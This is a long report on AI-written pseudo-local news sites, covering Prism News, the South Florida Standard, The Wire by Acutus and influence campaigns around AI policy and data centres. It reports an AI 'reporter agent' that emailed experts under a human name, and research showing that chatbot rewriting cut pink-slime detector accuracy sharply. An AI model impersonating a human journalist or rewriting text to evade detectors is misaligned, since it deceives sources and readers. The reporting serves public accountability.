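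Other errors were more serious. Prism's Michigan coverage put Traverse City in the wrong part of the state and gave the wrong reason for a petition to recall the county prosecutor. Its AI-generated illustrations changed people's race, and one showed sheriff's deputies rescuing flood victims in a life raft, a rescue that never happened. Interlochen Public Radio, where Howard works, interviewed the parent of a teenager who was attacked in a residential facility. The station withheld the teenager's name, but Prism's version of the story included it. Howard guesses that the software found the name in public records. Prism removed it after the station complained, but would not explain how it got there.

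The most serious documented consequences came in Gallup, New Mexico, during floods in July 2026. *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding* (Lohmann, 2026) reported that Prism McKinley County had published a story about a woman who drowned the year before, and that some residents thought she had died in the current floods, which had killed no one. Another story presented a March 2020 robbery at the local Walmart as recent and received about 250 shares. City officials had to use part of a meeting about the floods and a burst water main to decide whether to warn the public about the site. According to SAN's *When AI reports the news*, Prism then reported on the warning without mentioning that it was about Prism.

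Gallup's daily newspaper had closed that February. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Lohmann that Prism seemed to be taking much of its McKinley County news from Facebook posts because it had so little good reporting to draw on. Sites like Prism's rewrite existing news, so they are likely to be least accurate in places with little local reporting, where people most need news.

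Rewriting local news is much easier where somebody is still reporting it, which also helps to explain where such companies set up. Prism justified its launch by pointing to the spread of news deserts, yet it ran sites in Baltimore and Albuquerque, which have healthy local media. Another company, Nota, took down its AI-written local sites in spring 2026 after reporters found plagiarism. It had said it used Medill's data on news deserts to choose its first counties, but several of them were not on Medill's list, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026).

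Prism McKinley County had about 7,400 Facebook followers, far more than many of Metric Media's pages. That fits the fear that these sites do well where newspapers have closed, a fear the 2021 browsing data did not support. But one page is weak evidence. The site also launched in October, before the daily paper closed, and Gallup still has a weekly.

Prism disclosed its use of AI more openly than any other operator here. Each invented reporter had a small "AI" badge that linked to an explanation, and Prism admitted on its disclosure page that people did not edit individual articles before publication. It still gave its roughly 40 AI personas names and biographies. One of them, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", had an invented doctorate and wrote about a measles outbreak. Spin Class found no AI badges on Prism's social media accounts. People who shared the Walmart story on Facebook would have seen a local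 name and a headline.

This makes Prism a borderline case of pseudo-local news. It misrepresented its connection to the places it covered, but anyone who looked could find out who owned it, and the people who investigated it found no political slant.

The plan was to earn advertising revenue from a very large number of automated pages. The sites can't have earned much, since Koren said that most had very little traffic and that many had "virtually no readers at all" because Google had not yet indexed them. They went offline on August 13. Howard (2026) reported in *Prism News shuts down network* that a message on the empty website described the sites as an "initial experiment".

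### Sites with invented reporters

The South Florida Standard hid much more, including the fact that its staff did not exist. It described its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The site published three stories a day, and four on Easter Sunday. The Florida Trib's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026) reports that AI had produced the staff's photographs and biographies, and that the operators had used AI to rewrite articles taken from real outlets, largely the website Florida Politics.

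The site did not name its owner. Casey Frechette, who teaches journalism at the University of South Florida, examined the site's source code on behalf of The Florida Trib. He found that it shared code with two other sites, the Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download, and that all three contained links to The Discoverability Company in Philadelphia, which helps people push unwelcome results down in Google searches. The company's founder, Drew Chapin, who pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021, then acknowledged that the South Florida site was his.

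At least nine of the "reporters" on the three sites had the same names as people accused by prosecutors, or convicted, of fraud or conspiracy. One had sold Ferraris that didn't exist, and the reporter with his or her name covered cars. The site's administrators said AI had generated the names at random and any match was a coincidence. Nine such coincidences are hard to believe, especially as some of the reporters also had personal websites with links to Chapin's company. A search for a convicted person's name might show the reporter's many articles before the court case. Chapin would neither confirm nor deny that any of the accused or convicted people were clients.

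Chapin called the project a six-month experiment in how search engines rank local sites, though archived pages show the San Francisco site running in 2023. He had set up 17 sites with more than 3,500 pages, which attracted about 44,000 visitors. He said the experiment had not worked very well because search engines could distinguish his sites from real newspapers. But it had cost him almost nothing. He showed a reporter how to create a complete local news site, with staff and articles, in 15 minutes with a $10 web address and a short prompt.

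In May 2026 similar sites appeared in Western Australia under names such as The Mandurah Reader and The Bunbury Guardian. The Straits Times' *Rise of AI slop and ‘pink slime’ journalism* (2026) describes them as the first known case in Australia of whole news sites made of AI-generated pink slime. Much of their text came from ABC News, the national public broadcaster, reworded by AI and published under the names of invented reporters. The person responsible, who called the sites an "experiment", took them down after ABC journalists made inquiries. The Straits Times does not name that person or report any income from the sites, so their purpose remains unknown.

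Other Australian evidence is vaguer. *How AI ‘pink slop’ is hijacking Australian news and threatening election integrity* (2026), a Monash University press release published by The AIMN, quotes the researcher Robbie Fordyce, who warns that automated services are repackaging articles from well-known newspapers and that this practice is merging with slanted disinformation campaigns. The release doesn't name any networks or give figures.

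### Whether a commercial network could turn to advocacy

A network built to earn money from advertising or search traffic already has most of what a hidden sponsor would want, including local-sounding names and a steady supply of ordinary stories to surround the sponsored ones. Its owner would not need new writers to change the slant, because that takes only a new instruction to the model, as the leaked notes from DC Weekly show. A buyer would also acquire the archive, where a suspicious reader would find months of harmless local news.

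The South Florida Standard's administrators told The Florida Trib that they planned to build up the site's standing with search engines and then sell it to a "domain investor" who might turn it into a news property or newsletter. Kevin DeLuca, whose team at Yale tested readers' preferences for algorithmic sites, saw "obvious political uses" for such sites. He said they were ready to take money to place articles for campaigns that needed good publicity or companies that wanted to influence opinion.

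People buy news sites for their names and traffic. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that the owners of Brown Brothers Media had bought legitimate news sites and turned them into AI content farms. The owners say these sites get 50 million page views a month. Their business is attracting clicks, however, not selling political influence.

None of these investigations found a commercial AI-written network that someone later bought or hired for political advocacy. Koren said no government or political organization had approached Prism about distributing content. Spin Class raised the question of whether Prism's investors might want data on local audiences, which could be useful in politics, but offered no evidence that they did. Chapin's sites come closest to work for hire, if the reporters' names did belong to his clients, but those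 clients would be individuals with embarrassing search results. Metric Media, with its stories for clients, remains the better precedent for hired advocacy.

Such sales might also stay rare because a campaign has little reason to buy a local news site if anyone can make one in 15 minutes. It would pay for readers, but neither Chapin's sites nor most of Prism's had many. The exceptions would be pages that people already follow. Prism McKinley County's Facebook page was probably worth more to a local campaign than dozens of unread websites. Howard reported in August that Prism had removed the old links from its Facebook pages. He did not report that it had deleted the pages, so whoever controls them next may still be able to reach some of those followers.

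### Automatic detection

Software can identify the older kind of pink slime fairly well. For *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism*, published in December 2025, researchers at the University of Houston took a random sample of 40,000 articles from Horne and Gruppi's collection and removed near-duplicates. This eliminated about 76 per cent of the sample, compared with less than 10 per cent of a set of genuine local news.

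The articles that survived were still distinctive. They were short, and 60 per cent of their sentences had a single clause, compared with 44 per cent in genuine local news. When the researchers mapped articles by the similarity of their content, pink slime formed tight clusters around subjects such as share prices, crime reports and donations, while genuine local news was much more spread out.

The researchers then trained several programs to separate the two kinds. They gave each program an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines how many pink slime articles it catches with how often it is right when it flags one. The best program scored 89, but its score fell to about 49 after the researchers had commercial chatbots rewrite the pink slime articles. They describe this as a drop of up to 40 per cent, but it is 40 points, or about 45 per cent of the original score. Further training on rewritten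 articles raised the score to about 75, with little loss of performance on the originals.

Even 75 may be optimistic for current sites. The articles came from 2021 to 2023 and mostly started as templates, whereas Prism's began as other people's journalism, which is already varied and detailed. A program that learned to recognise templates could easily miss Prism's articles. General AI detectors would also flag articles from genuine newsrooms that use language models.

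Fake-news detection software does not reliably identify pink slime. The Houston researchers also ran pink slime articles through three such programs. Sixty per cent of the articles were flagged by none of the programs, and only 7 per cent were flagged by all three. The researchers had not checked the articles' accuracy themselves, but the result is what one would expect if most pink slime is accurate and selective.

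In the cases above, investigators mostly relied on evidence other than the writing itself. Frechette found shared code, and Leibowitz recognised his own test results. After DC Weekly began rewriting its stories, searches for its exact phrases stopped finding the originals, but Wack and colleagues could still match many stories to their sources because the operators had published on the same day as the source and used the same pictures.

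## The Wire by Acutus and the US debate on AI regulation

The Wire by Acutus was an anonymous news site whose mostly AI-written articles included attacks on people who campaign for AI regulation. It went online on December 29, 2025, and had run 94 articles when Model Republic exposed it on April 24, 2026. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a non-profit that investigates AI companies and criticizes OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston connected the site to a Republican public relations firm and, through that firm, to a political committee that OpenAI's president helps fund. The investigation left little doubt that AI wrote the site but did not prove who paid for it.

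Acutus presented itself as a wire service, like the Associated Press, rather than a town paper. It offered "independent reporting" that any publisher could reprint for free. Its About page mentioned an "editorial team", but the site named no owner, editors or reporters. It covered nuclear energy, cryptocurrency and Senate races. It also ran a surprising number of stories about New Hampshire and Maine for a national wire service, including some on Maine's drug policy. These regional stories later helped Johnston work out who might be running the site.

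### How Acutus made a story

The site's pages sent every visitor a file of code that included its private editing screens. An open web address also returned the whole story database, with a record of how each article came about. From these, Johnston reconstructed the process, which he presents as his best guess:

1. Someone fills in a form to create a topic. One field holds background information for the AI, and another suggests questions for an "AI interviewer".
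2. Software collects quotations. One tool extracts them from research notes, and an automated reporter can put questions to people in writing.
3. The operator presses a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", then "Regenerate" if the result is unsatisfactory.
4. An AI reviewer checks the draft's style, quotations, sources and facts, and gives it a further score named after the site. It flags problems and proposes corrections, which the operator presumably accepts or rejects.
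5. The operator publishes the story on the homepage and in a feed for other publishers.

The median time between resolving the first flagged problem in a story and resolving the last was 44 seconds, and the operator typically published 10 seconds later. That is too little time to call a source or look up many figures, but the operator may have read the drafts beforehand, which these times don't include.

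The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 published stories was "needs_revision". Johnston concludes that the operators published articles that their own software had marked as unready. That is the natural interpretation, although the software may have kept the old verdict after someone accepted its corrections. Even so, the operators evidently did not wait for a verdict that the stories were ready.

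The automated reporter appears to have used the name Michael Chen. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that the group received an email from Chen in February, asking for its response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. In April, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, received a similar email about an AI bill in Tennessee. It gave the full title of the planned article and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent it to Johnston, who could find no journalist named Michael Chen connected with the site.

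Chen was almost certainly software. A detector from Pangram Labs, whose software NewsGuard also uses, classified the email to Calvin as fully AI-generated, and the site's code refers to a "reporter agent". It is less clear whether a person approved the emails before they were sent.

At least one expert took such a request at face value. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he believed was the work of independent journalists. The article that quoted him was about hiring people for their skills, and it appeared eight days before a bill on the same subject headed to the House floor. Many other quotations seem to have come from existing web pages. Some were attributed to unnamed Republicans, several of them supposedly "close to Senate leadership", and Johnston suspects that the operators typed at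 least some of these into the system themselves.

### What it published about AI

About 15 per cent of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI. They cast doubt on Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and criticised both Democratic and Republican states for regulating the technology. They also blamed journalists and campaigners for violence against OpenAI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Acutus condemned PauseAI and wrote of "anti-technology extremism".

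One article targeted John Sherman, a former broadcast journalist who now campaigns on AI safety. He had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Any news outlet could fairly have criticised that remark, but Acutus also listed the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which was unrelated to the podcast, and reported asking each of them whether it would continue to work with him. According to the article, one had privately indicated that it no longer did. Such enquiries can drive away a person's clients even if nobody reads the story, so the site could do more harm than its tiny readership suggests.

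Most of the site's content was unrelated to AI. Johnston judged that more than a third of its articles read like paid advocacy for interests that included drug makers, cinemas, estate agents' trade groups, the gas and data-centre lobbies and several Republican Senate campaigns. If he is right, Acutus probably served a range of clients, and AI regulation was only one of the causes it promoted.

### Who was behind it

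Johnston's argument runs from the site to OpenAI through two firms and a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must report its donors. The evidence gets weaker along the way:

| Link | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | Documented | Which company's model the site used |
| Novus Public Affairs ran the site | Strong inference | A registration, a payment or an admission |
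| Targeted Victory was a client of Novus | Documented | What Novus did for it |
| A vendor of the super PAC Leading the Future used Acutus | Apparently so, by the super PAC's own account | The vendor's name and the articles it ordered |
| Leading the Future knowingly paid for articles | Inferred; the super PAC denies knowing of the site | A contract or an instruction |
| OpenAI funded or directed the site | No direct evidence | Any payment or instruction from the company |

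Pangram's detector marked 69 per cent of the articles as fully AI-written and 28 per cent as partly AI-written, and attributed the other three articles to people. Detectors make mistakes, and "partly" could cover anything from a machine draft that someone revised to a human draft that software polished. The database is better evidence, because it kept the earlier wording next to some of the suggested corrections in a field called "aiOriginalText". Johnston suggests that OpenAI's own models may have written the articles, which would break the company's rules on political campaigning, but he has no evidence for this.

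The evidence against Novus is circumstantial. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus, had written one and reposted another. Hynes, who lives in New Hampshire, also appeared in an Acutus article as an outside expert, praising the state governor's housing policy for "cutting red tape". The New Hampshire Home Builders Association, a Novus client, wanted that kind of deregulation.

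Another client was PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group. In January, Acutus published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that administer prescription drug plans. Ten days later, President Trump signed a reform of their business that PhRMA had lobbied for. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its internal list of sources included "PhRMA statements".

Together, these details make a connection with Novus very likely, but they don't show that Novus owned the site, which several firms may have shared. Johnston's article contains no reply from Hynes, Novus or Targeted Victory, and none of them appears to have commented publicly since.

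Novus listed Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client on its public client list. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation. The list proves that the two firms had a business relationship, but it doesn't show what work Novus did. Johnston also points out that Acutus made the same arguments as Leading the Future and that Hynes often reposted messages consistent with those arguments. These similarities are weak evidence of payment, because many people oppose AI regulation without being paid to.

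According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, the super PAC Leading the Future responded to the investigation by posting that it had not previously known about Acutus, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor. The super PAC appears to accept that one of its own vendors used the site, which Johnston had not been able to show. It did not say whether the vendor did so on its behalf or for another client. Obsolete also writes that Johnston caught Build American AI, the super PAC's non-profit arm, paying the vendor, but neither his article nor the super PAC's reply establishes that.

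The last link, to OpenAI, depends on two of its executives. Gizmodo, citing federal election records, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, advised on setting up the super PAC. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* called the links between OpenAI and Acutus circumstantial. OpenAI did not respond when he asked about them.

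OpenAI has since denied any role in the super PAC but has not specifically denied one in the site. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which the company published on June 1, says that OpenAI has never donated to a super PAC and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. It also says that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and it criticises astroturfing.

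Nathan Leamer, an ally of the super PAC who runs Build American AI, had described the relationship differently. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he told a reporter by text message that four entities fund his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future responded that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's donation as the company's, as people in Washington reportedly do. Obsolete quotes policy strategist Dave Kasten as saying that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants.

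Even a corporate donation to the super PAC would not show that OpenAI knew about Acutus. The claim in Johnston's headline that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it" goes further than his evidence. Calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" is also misleading, because the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million, together twice as much as the Brockmans.

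Johnston also has a personal stake in the story. He writes that the same political operation had used an anonymous X account to attack him. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Calvin, who supplied the original tip, during litigation over its restructuring. These interests hardly affect the evidence from the site's code, which any visitor could inspect, but they matter more where Johnston interpreted thin evidence. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* repeats his findings without independently confirming them.

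### Other messages from the same network

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties, according to Fortune (2025). It funds Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. The two groups ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override state AI rules. Such lobbying is ordinary, and the groups did it under their own names, but some of Build American AI's other messages hid who was paying for them.

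In spring 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. One of the people it approached was Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who specialises in covering such deals, and she wrote about the offer in WIRED. *The Influence Machine* reports that the campaign sought out lifestyle creators with left-of-centre audiences, who would not have seen who was paying for the videos. SM4 said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Moffatt.

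Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attack. In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several such accounts.

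The network had now blamed a vendor twice in about two months. Political groups do hire contractors whose work they barely supervise, so both explanations could be true. But SM4's account suggests that one of the super PAC's leaders oversaw at least one campaign with a hidden sponsor, which is a reason to be cautious about the PAC's denial over Acutus.

Build American AI also promoted a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each. These supporters may be sincere, but because the list grows with the advertising budget, its size is a poor measure of how many people already felt strongly about AI policy.

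An AI-written news site costs almost nothing compared with election advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost in June. The analysis also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

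Voters can learn little about the super PACs' interest in AI from their advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". But Google's public advertising library lists Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, as the sponsor of the Utah advertisement, whereas Acutus readers had nowhere to look up a sponsor.

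### Money from supporters of regulation

Groups that want stricter control of AI also pay for media. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how ControlAI, a British non-profit, turned to YouTube creators after attracting few viewers of its own. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

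The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit in this field, has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A separate programme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their content dealt with AI's effects on society.

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discuss these arrangements openly, and Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, has publicly answered questions about his paid post. That is considerably better than Build American AI's approach to influencers. But telling a newspaper about a payment is different from telling viewers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer does not report how clearly each video named its sponsor. Someone who saw only one clip by a Frame fellow might well not have known about the 60 per cent condition.

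The movement's backers can have commercial interests too. Two of its most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The industry's super PACs argue that the regulation the movement wants would favour Anthropic over its competitors. A donor can sincerely fear AI and also hold shares in a company that might benefit from new rules, but an audience would reasonably want to know about both.

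Public First Action, the main political group on this side, has a worse record on disclosure. Its only confirmed major funder is Anthropic, which gave it $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. According to *The Influence Machine*, the group gave super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it has not named, even though it lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

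Advocates of regulation also fund journalism, including Model Republic. Johnston's article carries his name, and his job as head of The Midas Project is public knowledge. Still, one reader commented under the Substack version that such articles should state who the author is and where the funding comes from, which is a fair request of a publication that investigates hidden sponsors.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a much larger accusation, that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg 2025). Wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the past decade, but they mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, not the general public. The Future of Life Institute's media budget is $1.2 million a year, while a single industry campaign against state laws cost $10 million. The Seismic Foundation,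 a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction last among its concerns about AI, after jobs and relationships. If these donors had created the distrust, extinction would presumably rank higher, since it is their main message.

No one appears to have found a fake newsroom like Acutus among supporters of regulation. That may partly reflect who is looking, since critics of the industry, including Johnston, uncovered most of what is known about its covert campaigns.

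### What exposure achieved

Hardly anyone seems to have read Acutus before April. Apart from the four posts on X, Johnston found almost nothing about it in Google searches beyond the site itself, and he does not identify any publisher that reprinted its stories. Plagiarism Today called it "a dismal failure" with almost no traffic, though nobody has published visitor figures. Some people may have read its claims in a chatbot's answer, which this evidence would not show. The operators had evidently considered that route, since they gave AI companies' crawlers permission to read the site.

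The site was still online in August but had published nothing new. Leading the Future ended the vendor's contract and also faced pressure from within OpenAI, where employees raised concerns about the super PAC with Lehane at a tense meeting in May. OpenAI published its statement soon afterwards. By October 31 the super PAC was losing donors, according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). Johnston's article should not be credited with all of this, because Acutus was only one of several embarrassments by then and the super PAC had also spent heavily in unpopular campaigns.

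Exposing such sites has had mixed results elsewhere. The Australian sites closed when journalists started asking questions, but the Russian operation behind DC Weekly built more sites. Exposure seems to work best when the operator, or a client, has a reputation to protect and little invested in the site. It does not stop a contractor from starting again under another name, which costs very little. Nobody has publicly identified the vendor that Leading the Future dismissed.

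The discovery also came late and depended on luck. Acutus had been publishing for nearly four months when one of its emails reached a lawyer who knew whom to ask. Its operators had also left their editing screens and production records open to the public, and a more careful operator could hide both fairly easily. Avoiding the emails would be harder, because a site that wants new quotations from real experts has to contact them, and they may check who is asking.

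## Data centre disputes in US towns in 2025 and 2026

The most active local argument about AI in the United States is over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. If pseudo-local news were a preferred tool for influencing AI policy, it should have appeared in these disputes. A limited search found no pseudo-local news site or imitation newspaper in any dispute over a particular data centre, though a site could have gone unnoticed, as Acutus did for nearly four months. Reporters have documented industry groups with civic names on one side and many AI-generated Facebook posts on the other.

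### Industry groups with civic names

The data centre industry has relied heavily on front groups, organizations with civic-sounding names that an industry funds or runs without prominently naming itself. Virginia Connects is the best documented. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) reports that the group spent about $700,000 in fiscal 2024 on mailers, texts and other messages to residents praising data centres. Its tax return lists Josh Levi as principal officer. Levi also heads the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

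Groups with similar names and websites have since appeared in other states. Those in Indiana, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Georgia and Oregon share a Google advertising identifier, the same kind of clue that Bengani used to connect Metric Media's sites.

Inside Climate News' *The Data Center Industry’s PR Blitz Is Backfiring* reports that North Carolina Connects advertised on television, radio and social media for two months without naming the coalition. In one advertisement, the group claimed that data centres pay their own energy costs so that "North Carolina families don't have to". The group did not mention that until early July most data centres in the state had paid no sales tax on electricity, which saved a 100-megawatt project up to $2.2 million a year. When a reporter asked about the group's backers, a coalition executive pointed to a statement that listed the coalition among the group's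 "stakeholders".

| Group | Who is behind it | Published spending | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Connects | The Data Center Coalition | About $700,000 in fiscal 2024 | Levi said the wider initiative represents a range of stakeholders and educates communities |
| North Carolina Connects | The Data Center Coalition | No figure | It represents industry "stakeholders", including the coalition |
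| Fauquier Forward, in Virginia | Its Facebook contact co-founded Gigaland, a data centre developer | No figure | None reported |
| Missourians for Data and Technology Advancement (MODATA) | It does not list its members; a public relations firm, Axiom Strategies, bought one of its advertisements | No figure | It represents businesses, utilities, labour organizations and developers |
| Elevate New Mexico | Unknown; a public affairs firm, APCO Worldwide, paid for some of its advertisements | No figure | APCO did not comment |

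MODATA's advertisement quoted the elected executive of Jefferson County, Missouri, who told a local television station that they knew nothing about the group. MODATA replied that it collects and amplifies positive comments from officials. The quotation may well have been genuine, but residents could easily have taken it for an endorsement.

Elevate New Mexico promoted Project Jupiter, a huge data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are developing in Doña Ana County. Its mailer showed a smiling young woman next to the words "A new day for New Mexico". Reporters at Source New Mexico found that she was a stock model and that the group's mailing address was in Alexandria, Virginia. The state's ethics commission has since sued to make the group register as a lobbyist.

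Three newspapers in the state, including the Albuquerque Journal and the Las Cruces Sun-News, also ran the campaign's advertisements on their front pages, according to CJR's *AI Data Centers in the Land of Diminished Local News* (2026). That may help explain why nobody has found an imitation newspaper in these disputes, since a sponsor that can advertise on a real paper's front page reaches its readers at once and doesn't need to create a fake one.

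Source New Mexico is an affiliate of States Newsroom, which is on NewsGuard's pink slime list. It therefore counts as a pink slime outlet under NewsGuard's broad definition, but its role in the fight over Project Jupiter was to expose a hidden sponsor.

Much larger sums have gone into openly political advertising. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that a group backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president says it has $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, starting in three battleground states. The group does not disclose its donors. *Revealed* (Donnelly and Takver, 2026) reports that at least $2.54 million was spent on television advertisements before the Ohio election. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) identifies the advertiser as Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future.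 The $50 million is what the group says it has, not what it has spent, and may overlap with the $2.54 million.

There is little evidence that any of this persuaded residents. Fauquier Forward posted dozens of TikTok videos that drew little response. Mitzi Parrott, whose land could border a proposed data centre in North Carolina, guessed as soon as she saw the advertisement that the industry was behind it. But people in her position are the most likely to be suspicious, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of other residents.

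There is no good evidence that the campaign backfired either, despite the headline in Inside Climate News. In a June and July poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61 per cent of US adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. But the poll was national, so it can't separate the effect of a few state advertising campaigns from that of everything else people had heard.

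Daisy Maldonado, a candidate for the Doña Ana County Commission, told Jackson and Totoni about a man who introduced himself as a community organizer and recruited people to speak well of Project Jupiter. She later learned that he worked for BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the companies involved. Others reported that he had spoken at commission meetings without naming his employer. These accounts come from local people, some of them opponents, and BorderPlex did not respond to them. If they are right, the company could reach the officials who would vote more directly than any website could.

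### AI-made posts against data centres

404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin" posting AI-generated images against data centres. A common image shows a message that a farmer has supposedly mown into a field, refusing to give up an inch of land. The spammers adapt the image to each state. The Michigan version has a huge lake beside the field and a water tower labelled "Michigan", while the message in the Kentucky version mentions bourbon and horses. One commenter pointed out that Facebook posts were attributing the same act to farmers in every state.

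A page for fans of the University of Alabama's football team, the Crimson Tide, posted an AI-generated picture of a woman in a field with the Alabama flag behind her. The caption said that an Alabama mother and daughter had turned down $26 million to keep a data centre off their 1,200-acre farm. The story was based on a real refusal of $26 million in Kentucky by Delsia Bare and her mother. The spammer seems to have taken Bare's story and likeness from local news coverage, moved both to Alabama and added a line about how deep "Alabama pride" runs.

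404 Media also counts the acreage as a mistake because the data centre would have covered 2,000 acres, but the caption gave the size of the farm, so that figure may be right. Another post kept the story in Kentucky but replaced the two women with an invented couple and two children. The Alabama post had 56 likes and five shares when 404 Media saw it, though other images in the same style had thousands of likes.

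Of the material in the data centre disputes, these pages come closest to pseudo-local news. They have local names and anonymous operators, and the Bare story shows the same reuse of real journalism as at Prism News. But they don't pose as newsrooms, and they appear to exist to earn money from advertisements and links. 404 Media could not identify any of the operators. Many of the pages gave the same contact address, and nobody there replied.

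The spammers probably followed public opinion more than they led it. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites two polls by Heatmap, a climate news outlet. Registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre near them in August 2025, but by May 2026 opposition had reached 71 per cent and support had fallen to 21 per cent. Michael Whitesides of Local Progress, a non-profit that works with local elected officials, told 404 Media that content farms were posting about data centres because opposition was so widespread and uncontroversial. This is plausible because content farms make money from clicks, which gives them a reason to pick popular causes. Dating the first posts would make it easier to confirm, but no one has done so.

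### Claims that China is behind the opposition

Supporters of data centres have also blamed the backlash on foreign influence. In May 2026 Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, accused the organizers of local protests of being proxies for the Chinese government, calling it "an irrefutable fact". Richards (2026) reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit.

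President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have also claimed that China is manufacturing the opposition. Crosby and Sims (2026), in *PopInfo Weekly*, trace the claim's popularity to a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that they say contains no evidence that China is driving the opposition.

Foreign involvement is plausible, since a Russian operation built DC Weekly and several imitation city newspapers. Masley reviewed the public evidence and found some ineffective bot accounts run by small organizations in China and elsewhere, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and grants from a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party. The grants went to fringe left-wing groups in the United States, which have lately focused more on data centres and helped to block them in one or two places.

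The grants are the most substantial of the three, but they show only who funds a few organizations. As in Knox County, a donation doesn't prove that the donor gave orders, and a billionaire's sympathies don't prove that Beijing organized a protest in Utah. The case against Virginia Connects is much stronger because the group's tax return links it to the industry. No comparable evidence has emerged about the residents' groups that O'Leary accused.

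### Projects in places with little reporting

Data centre developers often reach an agreement with local officials before residents know who the developer is. In 2023 the city of El Paso, Texas, made a deal with Wurldwide LLC, which was Meta under another name. The company received 35 years of tax reductions for a data centre that was then expected to cost $800 million. CJR reports that no local journalist learned of the deal at the time. Meta has since raised its planned investment to $10 billion, and the city has heard that breaking the contract might cost it more than a billion dollars.

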